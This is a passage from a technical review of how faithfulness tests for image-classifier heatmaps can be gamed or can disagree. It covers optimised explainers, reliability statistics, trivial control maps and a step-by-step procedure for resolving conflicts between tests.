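The mistake affects what Ra-NEM learns. Its training alternates between black, blurred and noisy replacements, and the preprint associates the black one with deletion. But training keeps the top pixels and replaces the others in all three cases, so Ra-NEM learns which pixels are sufficient. Training never tests whether the score falls when those pixels are removed.

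### Ra-NEM's results

The researchers tested Ra-NEM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers. Their main score is the insertion score (using a blurred baseline) minus the deletion score (using a black baseline).

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt) |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.456 (Integrated Gradients) |
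| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

NEMt is an earlier explainer network that selects one set of pixels instead of ranking them all. Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers, but its lead over the runner-up met the researchers' threshold for significance only on ConvNeXt. On VGG16 it came fifth. Møller and colleagues suggest that this happens because the explainer predicts each map from what it learned in training and doesn't check it against the classifier's output for that image.

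Some of the other results are partly independent of the training objective. A version of Ra-NEM trained only with noise scored 0.465 on ConvNeXt, almost the same as the full version, although the test used black and blur. The high score therefore doesn't depend on training with the same replacements as the test. Another measure, the Minimal Deletion Set, is how much of the image must be removed before the predicted class changes. For ResNet50 this was 16.8% with Ra-NEM, 24.2% with RISE and 31.3% with Integrated Gradients. Training never rewarded removing the top pixels, so this is useful evidence that they are often necessary as well as sufficient. However, it covers only two classifiers and uses black pixels, which Ra-NEM was also trained with.

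The preprint's remaining checks provide weaker evidence. Ra-NEM's maps changed the least on average when the researchers added slight noise to the image, but a map that never changed would do even better. Ra-NEM also passed the weight-randomisation check, with a rank correlation of 0.051 between the maps before and after randomisation. Møller and colleagues conclude that the explainer has not simply learned to outline objects, but an explainer that had would probably pass too, because it takes the classifier's features as input and random weights scramble those features.

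The researchers also report that the ranking of methods is stable across replacements. On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM leads with noise, black and blur, but the order of RISE and Integrated Gradients changes. RISE beats Integrated Gradients with each of the three replacements when both tests use the same one, but Integrated Gradients leads by 0.332 to 0.253 in the main results, which mix blur and black.

### Training on both scores

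In the preprint *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train an explainer called AHA on both tests, with deletion in its usual order. The training loss is the deletion score minus the insertion score, plus a small penalty for isolated bright pixels.

AHA uses a soft ranking instead of a strict one. It compares each region's map value with evenly spaced target values, one for each rank, and gives the region a larger share of the ranks whose targets are closer. It then rescales the shares until they add up to 1 for each region and for each rank. The sum of a region's shares of the first *k* ranks is the fraction of the region that belongs to the top *k*. With two regions, a temperature setting of 1 and no added noise, map values that differ by 0.1 give the regions shares of 0.51 and 0.49 in first place. If the values differ by 6, the shares are 0.95 and 0.05. The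 training images are blends in these proportions, so a small change in the map always changes the image slightly and provides a gradient.

Schinagl and colleagues expected that an explainer trained on single pixels would exploit weaknesses of the particular classifier. They therefore ranked square cells 8 to 32 pixels wide and varied the size and position of the grid during training.

On a ViT-B/16 classifier, AHA had a better deletion score (0.138) than the eight methods it was compared with. The next best was TIS, which removes subsets of a transformer's patches, at 0.142. TIS had a better insertion score than AHA, 0.638 against 0.611. AHA led on both scores after three refinement steps, but those steps optimise the explainer for the same two scores on the test image itself.

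The researchers also ran tests outside the training objective. Unrefined AHA scored best of four methods on ROAD, which fills the holes from neighbouring pixels to hide their shape, and came second on a test that takes the size of the map values into account. They also scored the maps against object outlines and concluded that the good results are not an artefact of the training objective. Overlap with objects can't show that, because an explainer could learn to outline objects regardless of what the classifier used.

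AHA's maps could plausibly score well without being faithful to the classifier. Its explainer processes the image with DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network, and doesn't use the classifier unless refinement is turned on. Randomising the classifier's weights would therefore leave the unrefined map unchanged until someone retrained the explainer. Schinagl and colleagues also applied an explainer trained for ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16. Its insertion score minus its deletion score fell only from 0.715 to 0.650, still above the 0.624 of MDA, a method that optimised its maps directly for ViT-B/16. They suggest that the two classifiers rely on similar evidence, but a neat object outline may also score well on almost any accurate classifier.

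In one experiment, the researchers planted a shortcut by fine-tuning ViT-B/16 with a white circle in every training image of sunglasses. The altered classifier then recognised every test image of sunglasses with a circle. The explainer, which had been trained on the original classifier, at first highlighted ordinary features of sunglasses, but the highlight moved to the circle over five refinement steps that used the altered classifier. Optimising the scores can therefore reveal a shortcut, but a developer who skipped refinement would have missed this one.

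### Reaching the same score by another route

In the preprint *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) optimised maps for the insertion score to find out what kinds of map score well. For each image separately, their method, EQO, searches for five nested masks that keep between 10% and 90% of the image, then averages them into a map.

On 3,000 ImageNet photographs, EQO's insertion score for ResNet50 was 0.849, while the best of the eleven existing methods scored 0.566. But EQO's maps were scattered fragments. It also had the worst deletion score of all the methods, 0.207, which is further evidence against treating the two tests as equivalent. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, as Møller and colleagues do, would not have exposed the problem, because EQO would still have ranked first, with 0.642.

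Zhang and McMillan then checked whether the retained pixels produced the score through the same internal features as the full image. Their test has three steps:

1. Run the full image and switch off channels (feature maps) near the end of the network, each time choosing the one that lowers the class probability most, until the probability has halved.
2. Keep those channels switched off and repeat the insertion test.
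3. Divide the new insertion score by the original one.

When the channels that mattered most for the full photograph were switched off in ResNet50, existing methods kept 34% to 46% of their insertion scores. EQO kept 82%, so most of its score didn't depend on those channels. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting. In a control on VGG16, switching off the same number of random channels left every method's score almost unchanged.

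The ratio doesn't prove that the route was entirely new. The search stops when the probability has halved, so the remaining channels may include some that also supported the original prediction. But when the researchers continued the search until only a quarter of the probability was left, EQO kept 73% of its score on VGG16, compared with 21% to 28% for the others. Its hidden activations were also much further from those of the full image, although Integrated Gradients did worse on one of the two similarity measures.

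One test starts with a completely black image. The researchers used EQO to try to produce each of 999 classes from it, and it succeeded 97.1% of the time on ResNet50. Replaced pixels took the average colour, a shade of grey, so the optimiser could draw a picture that the network recognised by choosing which pixels to replace and which to keep black. The black image contained no evidence for any class, so the evidence must have come from the mask.

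Zhang and McMillan's remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any optimisation step that would push a hidden activation further from its value for the full image. With the strictest version, the insertion score fell from 0.849 to 0.590, which was still slightly higher than any existing method's. The share that remained after the channel test fell from 82% to 42%, and the black image produced the requested class only 0.1% of the time. With a looser version, the channel ratio on VGG16 was normal, but the black image still produced the requested class 95.2% of the time, so the channel test can miss the problem. The equivalent test for a vision transformer hides patches instead of channels, and it didn't separate EQO from two established methods.

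Any partial image changes the hidden activations, so the model can't process it exactly as it processed the full image. Zhang and McMillan therefore use their measures to compare methods and don't set a threshold at which a map becomes unfaithful.

### Whether the curve defines faithfulness

People who disagree about these methods may be using different definitions of a good explanation. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues for optimisation on the grounds that every score implies such a definition, namely the explanation that scores best, and that a search procedure can look for that explanation directly. If a developer accepts the insertion curve as the definition, it makes little sense to object that a map scores too well. Møller and colleagues make their argument conditional in this way, as their title suggests.

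The best ranking of pixels can depend on what replaces the removed pixels, as Picard and colleagues showed, and on whether the test is insertion or deletion. Someone who defines faithfulness by a curve therefore has to specify both, and the claim narrows to saying that these pixels are enough to produce a high score against this replacement.

The parts of an image that are enough for a classifier to recognise an object can differ from the parts that drove its score on the original image. In one of Ra-NEM's maps for ConvNeXt, the shaft of a hammer and the outline of its head are bright. Møller and colleagues conclude that the classifier doesn't need most of the hammerhead. But an outline on a plain background is also a line drawing of a hammer, which the classifier might recognise even if it had relied on the metal surface in the photograph. Blurring the surface while leaving the outline sharp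 would help decide between these explanations.

Schinagl and colleagues treat the scores as stand-ins for explanation quality, although they train on those scores. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, goes further and cites Fake-CAM, the nearly all-ones map, as evidence that such scores miss the model's reasoning. Fake-CAM is weak evidence against these two tests, because it exploited average drop and did badly on deletion. EQO is stronger evidence, at least against insertion, because it beat every other method on insertion and could do the same without a photograph.

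### Tests that training did not reward

If an optimised map shows the evidence the classifier actually uses, it should also score well on tests it wasn't optimised for. The table shows which of these tests the researchers ran on each method.

| Test | Ra-NEM | AHA | EQO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar replacement | Good on one classifier | Good, using ROAD | Not run |
| Removing the top pixels first | Good on two classifiers | Part of its training | Poor |
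| Planted feature | Not run | Found after refinement | Not run |
| Same internal route | Not run | Not run | Poor |
| Black image | Not run | Not run | Poor |

EQO's failures don't show that Ra-NEM or AHA has the same problem. EQO can adjust every pixel freely for each image, while Ra-NEM and AHA each learn one explainer that has to work across thousands of images. AHA's coarse cells also make it harder to draw fine lines. Ra-NEM trains on individual pixels and can draw finer lines, so the channel test would be particularly useful for it.

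A planted feature would be a more direct test, because its location is known and the result doesn't depend on how researchers define an internal route. They could train a classifier that has to use a watermark, as Zhou, Booth and colleagues did, then train Ra-NEM's explainer on it. If the map ranked other pixels above the watermark, the explainer would be either exploiting the score or failing to find the evidence. Success would be less conclusive. Restoring a small watermark is also the easiest way to raise the score, but on an ordinary photograph, where the evidence is spread out, drawing an outline may be easier than restoring what the classifier used.

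## When the tests disagree

Two tests can rank the same heatmaps in opposite orders for three reasons. The scores may vary so much between images that the order is partly due to chance, in which case the developer needs more images. The tests may measure different properties, so that both orders are right and the developer has to decide which property matters. Or one test may give good scores to maps that contain no information about the classifier, in which case the developer should stop relying on that test.

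### Treating each image as a judge

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, measured the consistency of heatmap tests using inter-rater reliability, which psychologists use to check whether several people rating the same subjects agree. They treated each test image as a rater, and the order of the heatmap methods' scores on that image as its ranking. If RISE scores higher than Grad-CAM on nearly every image, a developer can expect the same order on the next one.

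Krippendorff's alpha measures this agreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement between the images' rankings and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and an alpha of 0 means that the images agree no more than chance would produce.

With only two methods and many images, the formula reduces to α = (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of images on which the first method ranks higher. Alpha is 0.04 when *p* is 60%, 0.36 when it is 80% and 0.64 when it is 90%. Researchers often call an alpha below 0.65 unreliable, so with two methods, the same one has to rank higher on just over 90% of the images to reach that threshold. With more methods and no ties, alpha is close to the average rank correlation between two images' rankings.

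Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are 32 × 32 pixels. They compared four heatmap methods and an edge detector. In two tests, they replaced up to 100 pixels and recorded the fall in the score, starting with the highest-ranked pixels in one test and the lowest-ranked in the other. In a third, they replaced single pixels and correlated each pixel's map value with the change in the score. The table shows alpha for two kinds of replacement, with and without the edge map among the methods. For the first two tests, it gives the values after 100 pixels had been replaced.

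| Test | Average colour | Average colour, no edge map | Random colours | Random colours, no edge map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Lowest-ranked first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Single pixels | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Every value is well below 0.65. The edge map often raises alpha because it ranks in about the same place for most images. Adding one obviously bad method can therefore make a test look more reliable without helping it separate the other methods, and alphas from studies with different sets of methods aren't directly comparable.

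Average scores can be precise even when alpha is low. If 60% of 10,000 images prefer one method, that majority is almost certainly not due to chance, even though alpha is only 0.04. Tomsett and colleagues' intervals for the average scores were very narrow. A developer choosing one method for a whole collection can use these averages, but a doctor looking at a single heatmap can't assume that the method that is better on average is better for that patient.

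The rankings may also differ between images because one method is more faithful for frogs and another for ships. Tomsett and colleagues found that scores depended on the class, but they acknowledge that their data can't separate the effects of the network, the heatmap method and the test. When the test uses random replacement colours, a developer can isolate some of the noise by repeating it on the same image with new colours. Any change in that image's ranking comes from the test, because the network and the heatmaps are the same.

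### Training the network to expect damage

Some of the inconsistency may arise because networks respond erratically to damaged images. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, tried to reduce it by training a ResNet-50 on masked and blurred images as well as normal ones, with a loss function that discourages overconfidence. They then compared alpha for eight tests and twelve heatmap methods on five image collections.

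On photographs of cars, the test that masks the highlighted regions became much more consistent, with alpha rising from 0.07 to 0.36. But alpha fell from 0.61 to 0.50 for average drop, which keeps the highlighted regions and masks the rest, and from 0.53 to 0.42 for a test that restores one region at a time. Across all the tests and collections, alpha rose by an average of 0.07.

Gomez and Mouchère also estimated what share of the original images a test needs to identify the same best method. The new training reduced that share from 47% to 29% for four CAM methods. It increased the share from 70% to 76% for four methods that edit the image, including RISE and occlusion, so the benefit depends on which methods a developer wants to compare.

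Retraining also produces a different network, so the approach is most useful when the developer plans to release the retrained one. On the bird photographs, the retrained network was 73.9% accurate on normal images, compared with 76.6% for the original.

### Consistency without accuracy

In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) report higher alphas for tests based on mosaics of four photographs, two of which show the class that the map explains. One score, precision, is the share of the map's positive values that falls on those two photographs. Another, sensitivity, is the share of the map's total within those two photographs that is positive rather than negative.

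For four heatmap methods on ImageNet mosaics, alpha ranged from 0.49 to 0.85 with a ResNet50 and from 0.52 to 0.67 with the smaller VGG11. These ranges cover seven scores, but only five are distinct, because the other two are each 1 minus one of the five and so have the same alpha.

Fresz and colleagues also made mosaics of two breeds of mountain dog that look almost alike, and expected the maps to do little better than chance. On the ResNet50, alpha was only 0.24 for precision but 0.98 for sensitivity. This may be because a method that never gives negative values has, by definition, a sensitivity of 1 wherever it puts the positive ones. One of the four methods, B-cos, gives almost no negative values, so it can rank highly on nearly every mosaic even if it doesn't find the right dogs.

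Average drop is another example. Its alpha of 0.61 on Gomez and Mouchère's car photographs was higher than any value in Tomsett and colleagues' experiment, yet a map that highlights the whole image gets a perfect score. Tomsett and colleagues note that a test must be reliable to be valid, but that reliability isn't enough.

MetaQuantus, which Hedström and colleagues used to score the reliability of the weight-randomisation check, requires a test's results to stay stable under slight disturbances and also to change under severe ones. Its scores are a different measure from alpha, so the two can't be compared directly.

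### One classifier, three winners

Tests can still disagree when nothing is random and the classifier behaves sensibly, as deletion and insertion did in the four-patch example. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* calls two tests rank-non-equivalent if they rank the same two explanations in opposite orders for at least one model and one input. The preprint uses a single example, applied here to an image with four regions, to prove that three common tests are rank-non-equivalent.

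The full image scores 20. Removing one region lowers the score by 12 for region 1, 3 for region 2, 2 for region 3 and 1 for region 4. The tests also depend on the scores of some pairs of regions on their own, which are 1 for regions 1 and 2, 7 for regions 2 and 3, 6 for regions 3 and 4, and 5 for regions 1 and 4.

The tests compare three maps. Infidelity checks how well a map's values predict how much the classifier's score falls when a single region is removed. Of the other two tests, one keeps the two regions with the highest values in the map and the other removes them.

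| Map values for regions 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Fall when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Fall when the top two are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each map does better on one test. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any one region, but keeping only its top two regions gives a score of just 1. Testing more images wouldn't settle which map is best, because there is no noise to average out. Unnatural images can't explain the conflict either, because the scores are fixed by definition and removing a region never raises them.

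### Three choices inside every test

The preprint describes each test by three choices: which edited images to compare with the original, how to judge the classifier's response to each one, and how to combine the judgments into one score. Four tests for heatmaps differ as follows:

| Test | Edited images | What counts as a good response | How the test combines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, scored by AOPC | The highest-ranked regions replaced, in several amounts | A large fall in the score | Average |
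| Insertion | Only the highest-ranked regions restored, in several amounts | A high score | Average |
| Infidelity | Random changes to the image | A fall close to the one the map predicts | Average of squared errors |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of regions replaced, all the same size | A larger fall where the map's values add up to more | Correlation |

The researchers argue that these differences arise because a heatmap doesn't specify what a bright region means. It may mean that the score depends on that region, that the region is enough to produce the score, or that removing it would lower the score by a certain amount. Any test of whether the map is right has to use one of these meanings. The researchers conclude that a developer should justify the choice of meaning by how people will use the explanation, instead of searching for one correct test.

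The case study is the notice US lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the main reasons. In the example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to a risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. A Shapley method splits the 4 points into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and recent applications. But correcting an error in the credit history alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed item. The split is a defensible way to divide responsibility, but it doesn't help an applicant find the most useful correction.

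Testing each factor by changing it alone can also fail, because this misses redundant factors, like the two printed letters on the hospital's X-ray.

The case study also covers the choice of reference applicant, who serves the same purpose as the pixels that replace a region in an image test. The preprint favours an applicant who only just qualified over one with excellent credit, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused instead of approving. By the same reasoning, a test of why a classifier reported a collapsed lung instead of a normal one should replace the region with normal lung, not with black.

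This account fits tests that compare a classifier's outputs, and the preprint limits its claims to those tests. It doesn't cover Zhang and McMillan's test of whether the model scores a partial image through the same internal process as the full one. People who disagree about whether that process matters disagree about what faithfulness is, and specifying how the heatmap will be used may not resolve that.

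The account also can't rescue a test that rewards useless maps, as average drop does when a map highlights everything.

### Scores that trivial maps can win

A developer can look for such failures by running control maps, such as an edge detector's output, through the test. In Tomsett and colleagues' experiment, gradient times input and SHAP did best when the highest-ranked pixels were altered first. When the lowest-ranked pixels were altered first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a method related to LRP, did best, and gradient times input came last. The edge detector doesn't use the network, so its success shows a fault in the lowest-first test.

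Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that edge maps give their lowest values to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas removes little information. The second is that gradient times input and SHAP also produce negative values, so the test first removed the pixels they mark as evidence against the class. Removing such pixels should raise the score, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so the score could barely rise on those. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was at most 80%, both methods beat a random order.

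Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, looked for maps that would fool a composite score. The score is ADCC, the combined metric that Poppi and colleagues proposed after Fake-CAM exposed the weakness of average drop:

ADCC = 3 / [ 1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop) ].

Complexity is the map's average value. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a new map computed from the masked image. The score is a harmonic mean, so one very low component pulls it down. Fake-CAM, which is 1 almost everywhere, scores low because its complexity is close to 1, which makes the 1 − complexity component close to 0.

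The researchers' new control, HalfCAM, is a map with the value 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1, so its complexity is only 0.5. Multiplying the image by this map dims it without hiding anything, so the network can often still recognise the class. If the two odd pixels are always in the same place, the map is the same for every image and every network. The map of the masked image is then identical to the original map, and coherency is 1. With an average drop of 10%, ADCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 1.11) = 0.73.

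Domeniconi and colleagues ran the controls on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. HalfCAM's average drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real heatmap methods, but it scored low on ROAD, which fills removed pixels from their neighbours. ROAD uses only how the heatmap ranks the pixels, and almost all of HalfCAM's pixels are tied.

### Checking the scores against known answers

Domeniconi and colleagues then tested which scores agree with known answers. They drew six classes of shape (circles, squares and triangles, each filled or empty) on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every class used the same backgrounds, so the background couldn't predict the class, and the networks classified about 99% of the images correctly. For ten heatmap methods, the researchers measured how closely each map matched the shape's pixels and correlated this with the map's score on each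 test.

Average drop had the weakest correlation. The strongest was for the researchers' own score, ARCC, which replaces the average-drop term in ADCC with ROAD:

ARCC = 3 / [ 1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/ROAD ].

Here, ROAD is the classifier's probability after removing the lowest-ranked pixels minus its probability after removing the highest-ranked pixels, averaged over removing 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels. On FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well, and average drop was again the weakest.

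ARCC's advantage on the shapes may come partly from its complexity term, which rewards small highlights. Many of the shapes are small, so this term should make ARCC agree with the answers more often. The answers are also uncertain. A network has to look inside a circle to tell whether it is empty, so if the answer marks only the outline, a faithful map that includes the inside would lose points.

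Unlike ROAD, ARCC also depends on the size of the map's values. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value in a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of 1/8, which turns 0.01 into 0.56 and makes faint regions look important. The pixel order stayed the same, so ROAD remained at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. ARCC's sensitivity to size is an improvement if viewers will read brightness as an amount, but irrelevant if they need only the order.

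The formula can also go wrong when a map is worse than random, because ROAD is then negative. If ROAD is −0.5 and the other two components are both 0.8, the formula gives 3/(1.25 + 1.25 − 2) = 6, although a perfect map scores 1. Software that uses ARCC has to treat negative components as failures.

Domeniconi and colleagues use ARCC to support their own heatmap method, RefineCAM, which multiplies the maps from several layers. On a ResNet18, RefineCAM raised the ARCC of Grad-CAM++ from 0.37 to 0.51. But multiplying maps with values between 0 and 1 tends to leave a smaller highlight, which ARCC rewards. A deletion test and a planted feature would better show whether the smaller highlight is also more faithful.

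### When people do better with another map

A heatmap method can also score better than others on the metrics but do worse when people use its maps. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) recruited 166 graduates in information and communication technology and showed each of them maps from just one of three methods (Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation). Among other tasks, participants used the maps to estimate how accurate an image classifier was. The researchers also scored the three methods with metrics for faithfulness, stability, simplicity and localisation.

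Guided backpropagation had the best metric scores overall, but Grad-CAM helped participants most. The three groups did not differ in how much they trusted the maps or how satisfied they were with them. This doesn't establish that the methods are equally trusted, because the study had slightly fewer than the 174 participants it needed to detect small to medium differences.

Some metrics were associated with how well participants understood the classifier, but often in a counterintuitive direction. Kares and colleagues conclude that metrics and user studies complement each other, and question whether metrics can replace user studies. They also cite earlier work in which faithfulness metrics did not predict how well people anticipated a classifier's output, and localisation metrics did not predict how well people judged whether a prediction was correct.

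The results don't show that Grad-CAM was more faithful, since people may find a single warm patch easier to interpret than a set of edges even if the edges describe the network better. The metrics don't show that guided backpropagation was more faithful either. They measure simplicity and stability, and its maps had barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network. A hospital that wants its doctors to catch errors has to test the maps with doctors, while a developer checking whether the classifier relies on a shortcut has to test whether the maps match the classifier.

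### What each test can miss

The table lists the main tests, the question each one asks and one way each can go wrong in either direction.

| Test | Question | How an unfaithful map can pass | How a faithful map can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight randomisation | Does the map depend on what the network learned? | It is noise, so it changes every time | The image has only one object, and a random network responds to it too |
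| Deletion | Does the score fall without the top regions? | It ranks irrelevant regions as highly as the evidence | Other evidence keeps the score high |
| Insertion | Are the top regions enough for a high score? | Its pixels draw a picture that the network recognises | The most necessary region is not enough by itself |
| Average drop | Does the score survive masking the rest? | It highlights everything | The masking itself disturbs the network |
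| Infidelity | Do the map's values predict changes in the score? | It is blank, and the edits barely change the score | The evidence works in combination, which separate values can't describe |
| ROAR | Do retrained networks lose accuracy without the top regions? | It is blurry, so it removes whole objects | New networks learn from other evidence or from the shape of the holes |
| ROAD | Does removing the top regions first hurt more than removing the lowest first? | Its large patches are hard to fill in | Small holes are easy to fill in, so the evidence remains |
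| Planted feature | Does the map find a feature that the network uses? | The feature is unusually easy to find | The network also uses the pixels around the feature |
| Localisation score | Does the map overlap the annotation? | It is a centred blob, and the object is in the centre | The network uses something outside the annotation |
| User performance | Does the map help people predict or correct the model? | Its errors happen to warn users of wrong predictions | People misread it |

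The planted-feature row assumes that researchers have checked that the network uses the feature, and that the benchmark doesn't count highlighted suppressors as errors.

### Reading a conflict

When two tests disagree about two maps, a developer can work through the possible causes in order, starting with the cheapest to check:

1. **Confirm that the tests match.** Both should use the same network, images, class and output, either logit or probability. The map should explain that same output.
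2. **Run control maps through both tests.** Include noise, a centred blob, an edge map and a constant map such as HalfCAM. If a control does as well as the real maps, the test can't decide between them on these images.
3. **Measure the difference on each image.** Average the differences and calculate an interval by resampling whole scenes or patients. If the interval for either test includes 0, that test hasn't established an order, so there may be no conflict. Report the share of images that prefer each map as well.
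4. **Change the replacement.** If the order reverses, the result depends on what the test compares the image with. Choose the replacement that fits the question, and report the other result too.
5. **Test the disputed regions directly.** Remove each region alone, remove them together, and keep each one on an otherwise empty image. The results show whether the regions are redundant, work only in combination or have no effect.
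6. **Choose the test that fits the decision.** If the tests still disagree, they probably ask different questions. Name the question each one answers instead of averaging the scores.

In Jia and colleagues' results on photographs of manufactured objects, for example, Grad-CAM was well ahead of RISE on deletion for their ResNet18, but RISE was slightly ahead on insertion. The developer would first need scores for a random order on the same photographs, and intervals for both differences between Grad-CAM and RISE. The insertion difference is small enough that its interval might include zero.

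The developer should check the replacement next, because the classifier may treat a black patch as a defect. If blackening patches on undamaged items raises the "defective" score, black is a poor replacement. The developer could then fill the regions with normal material from photographs of undamaged items, which are easy to get in a factory.

If Grad-CAM still scored better on deletion and RISE on insertion, the developer would cover and restore the regions that the two maps rank differently. These edits might show that either of two scratches on an item is enough for the classifier to reject it. A map that highlights either scratch would then be enough for an inspector who wants one sufficient reason for the rejection, but an engineer who wants to know what repairs would change the decision needs a map that highlights both.
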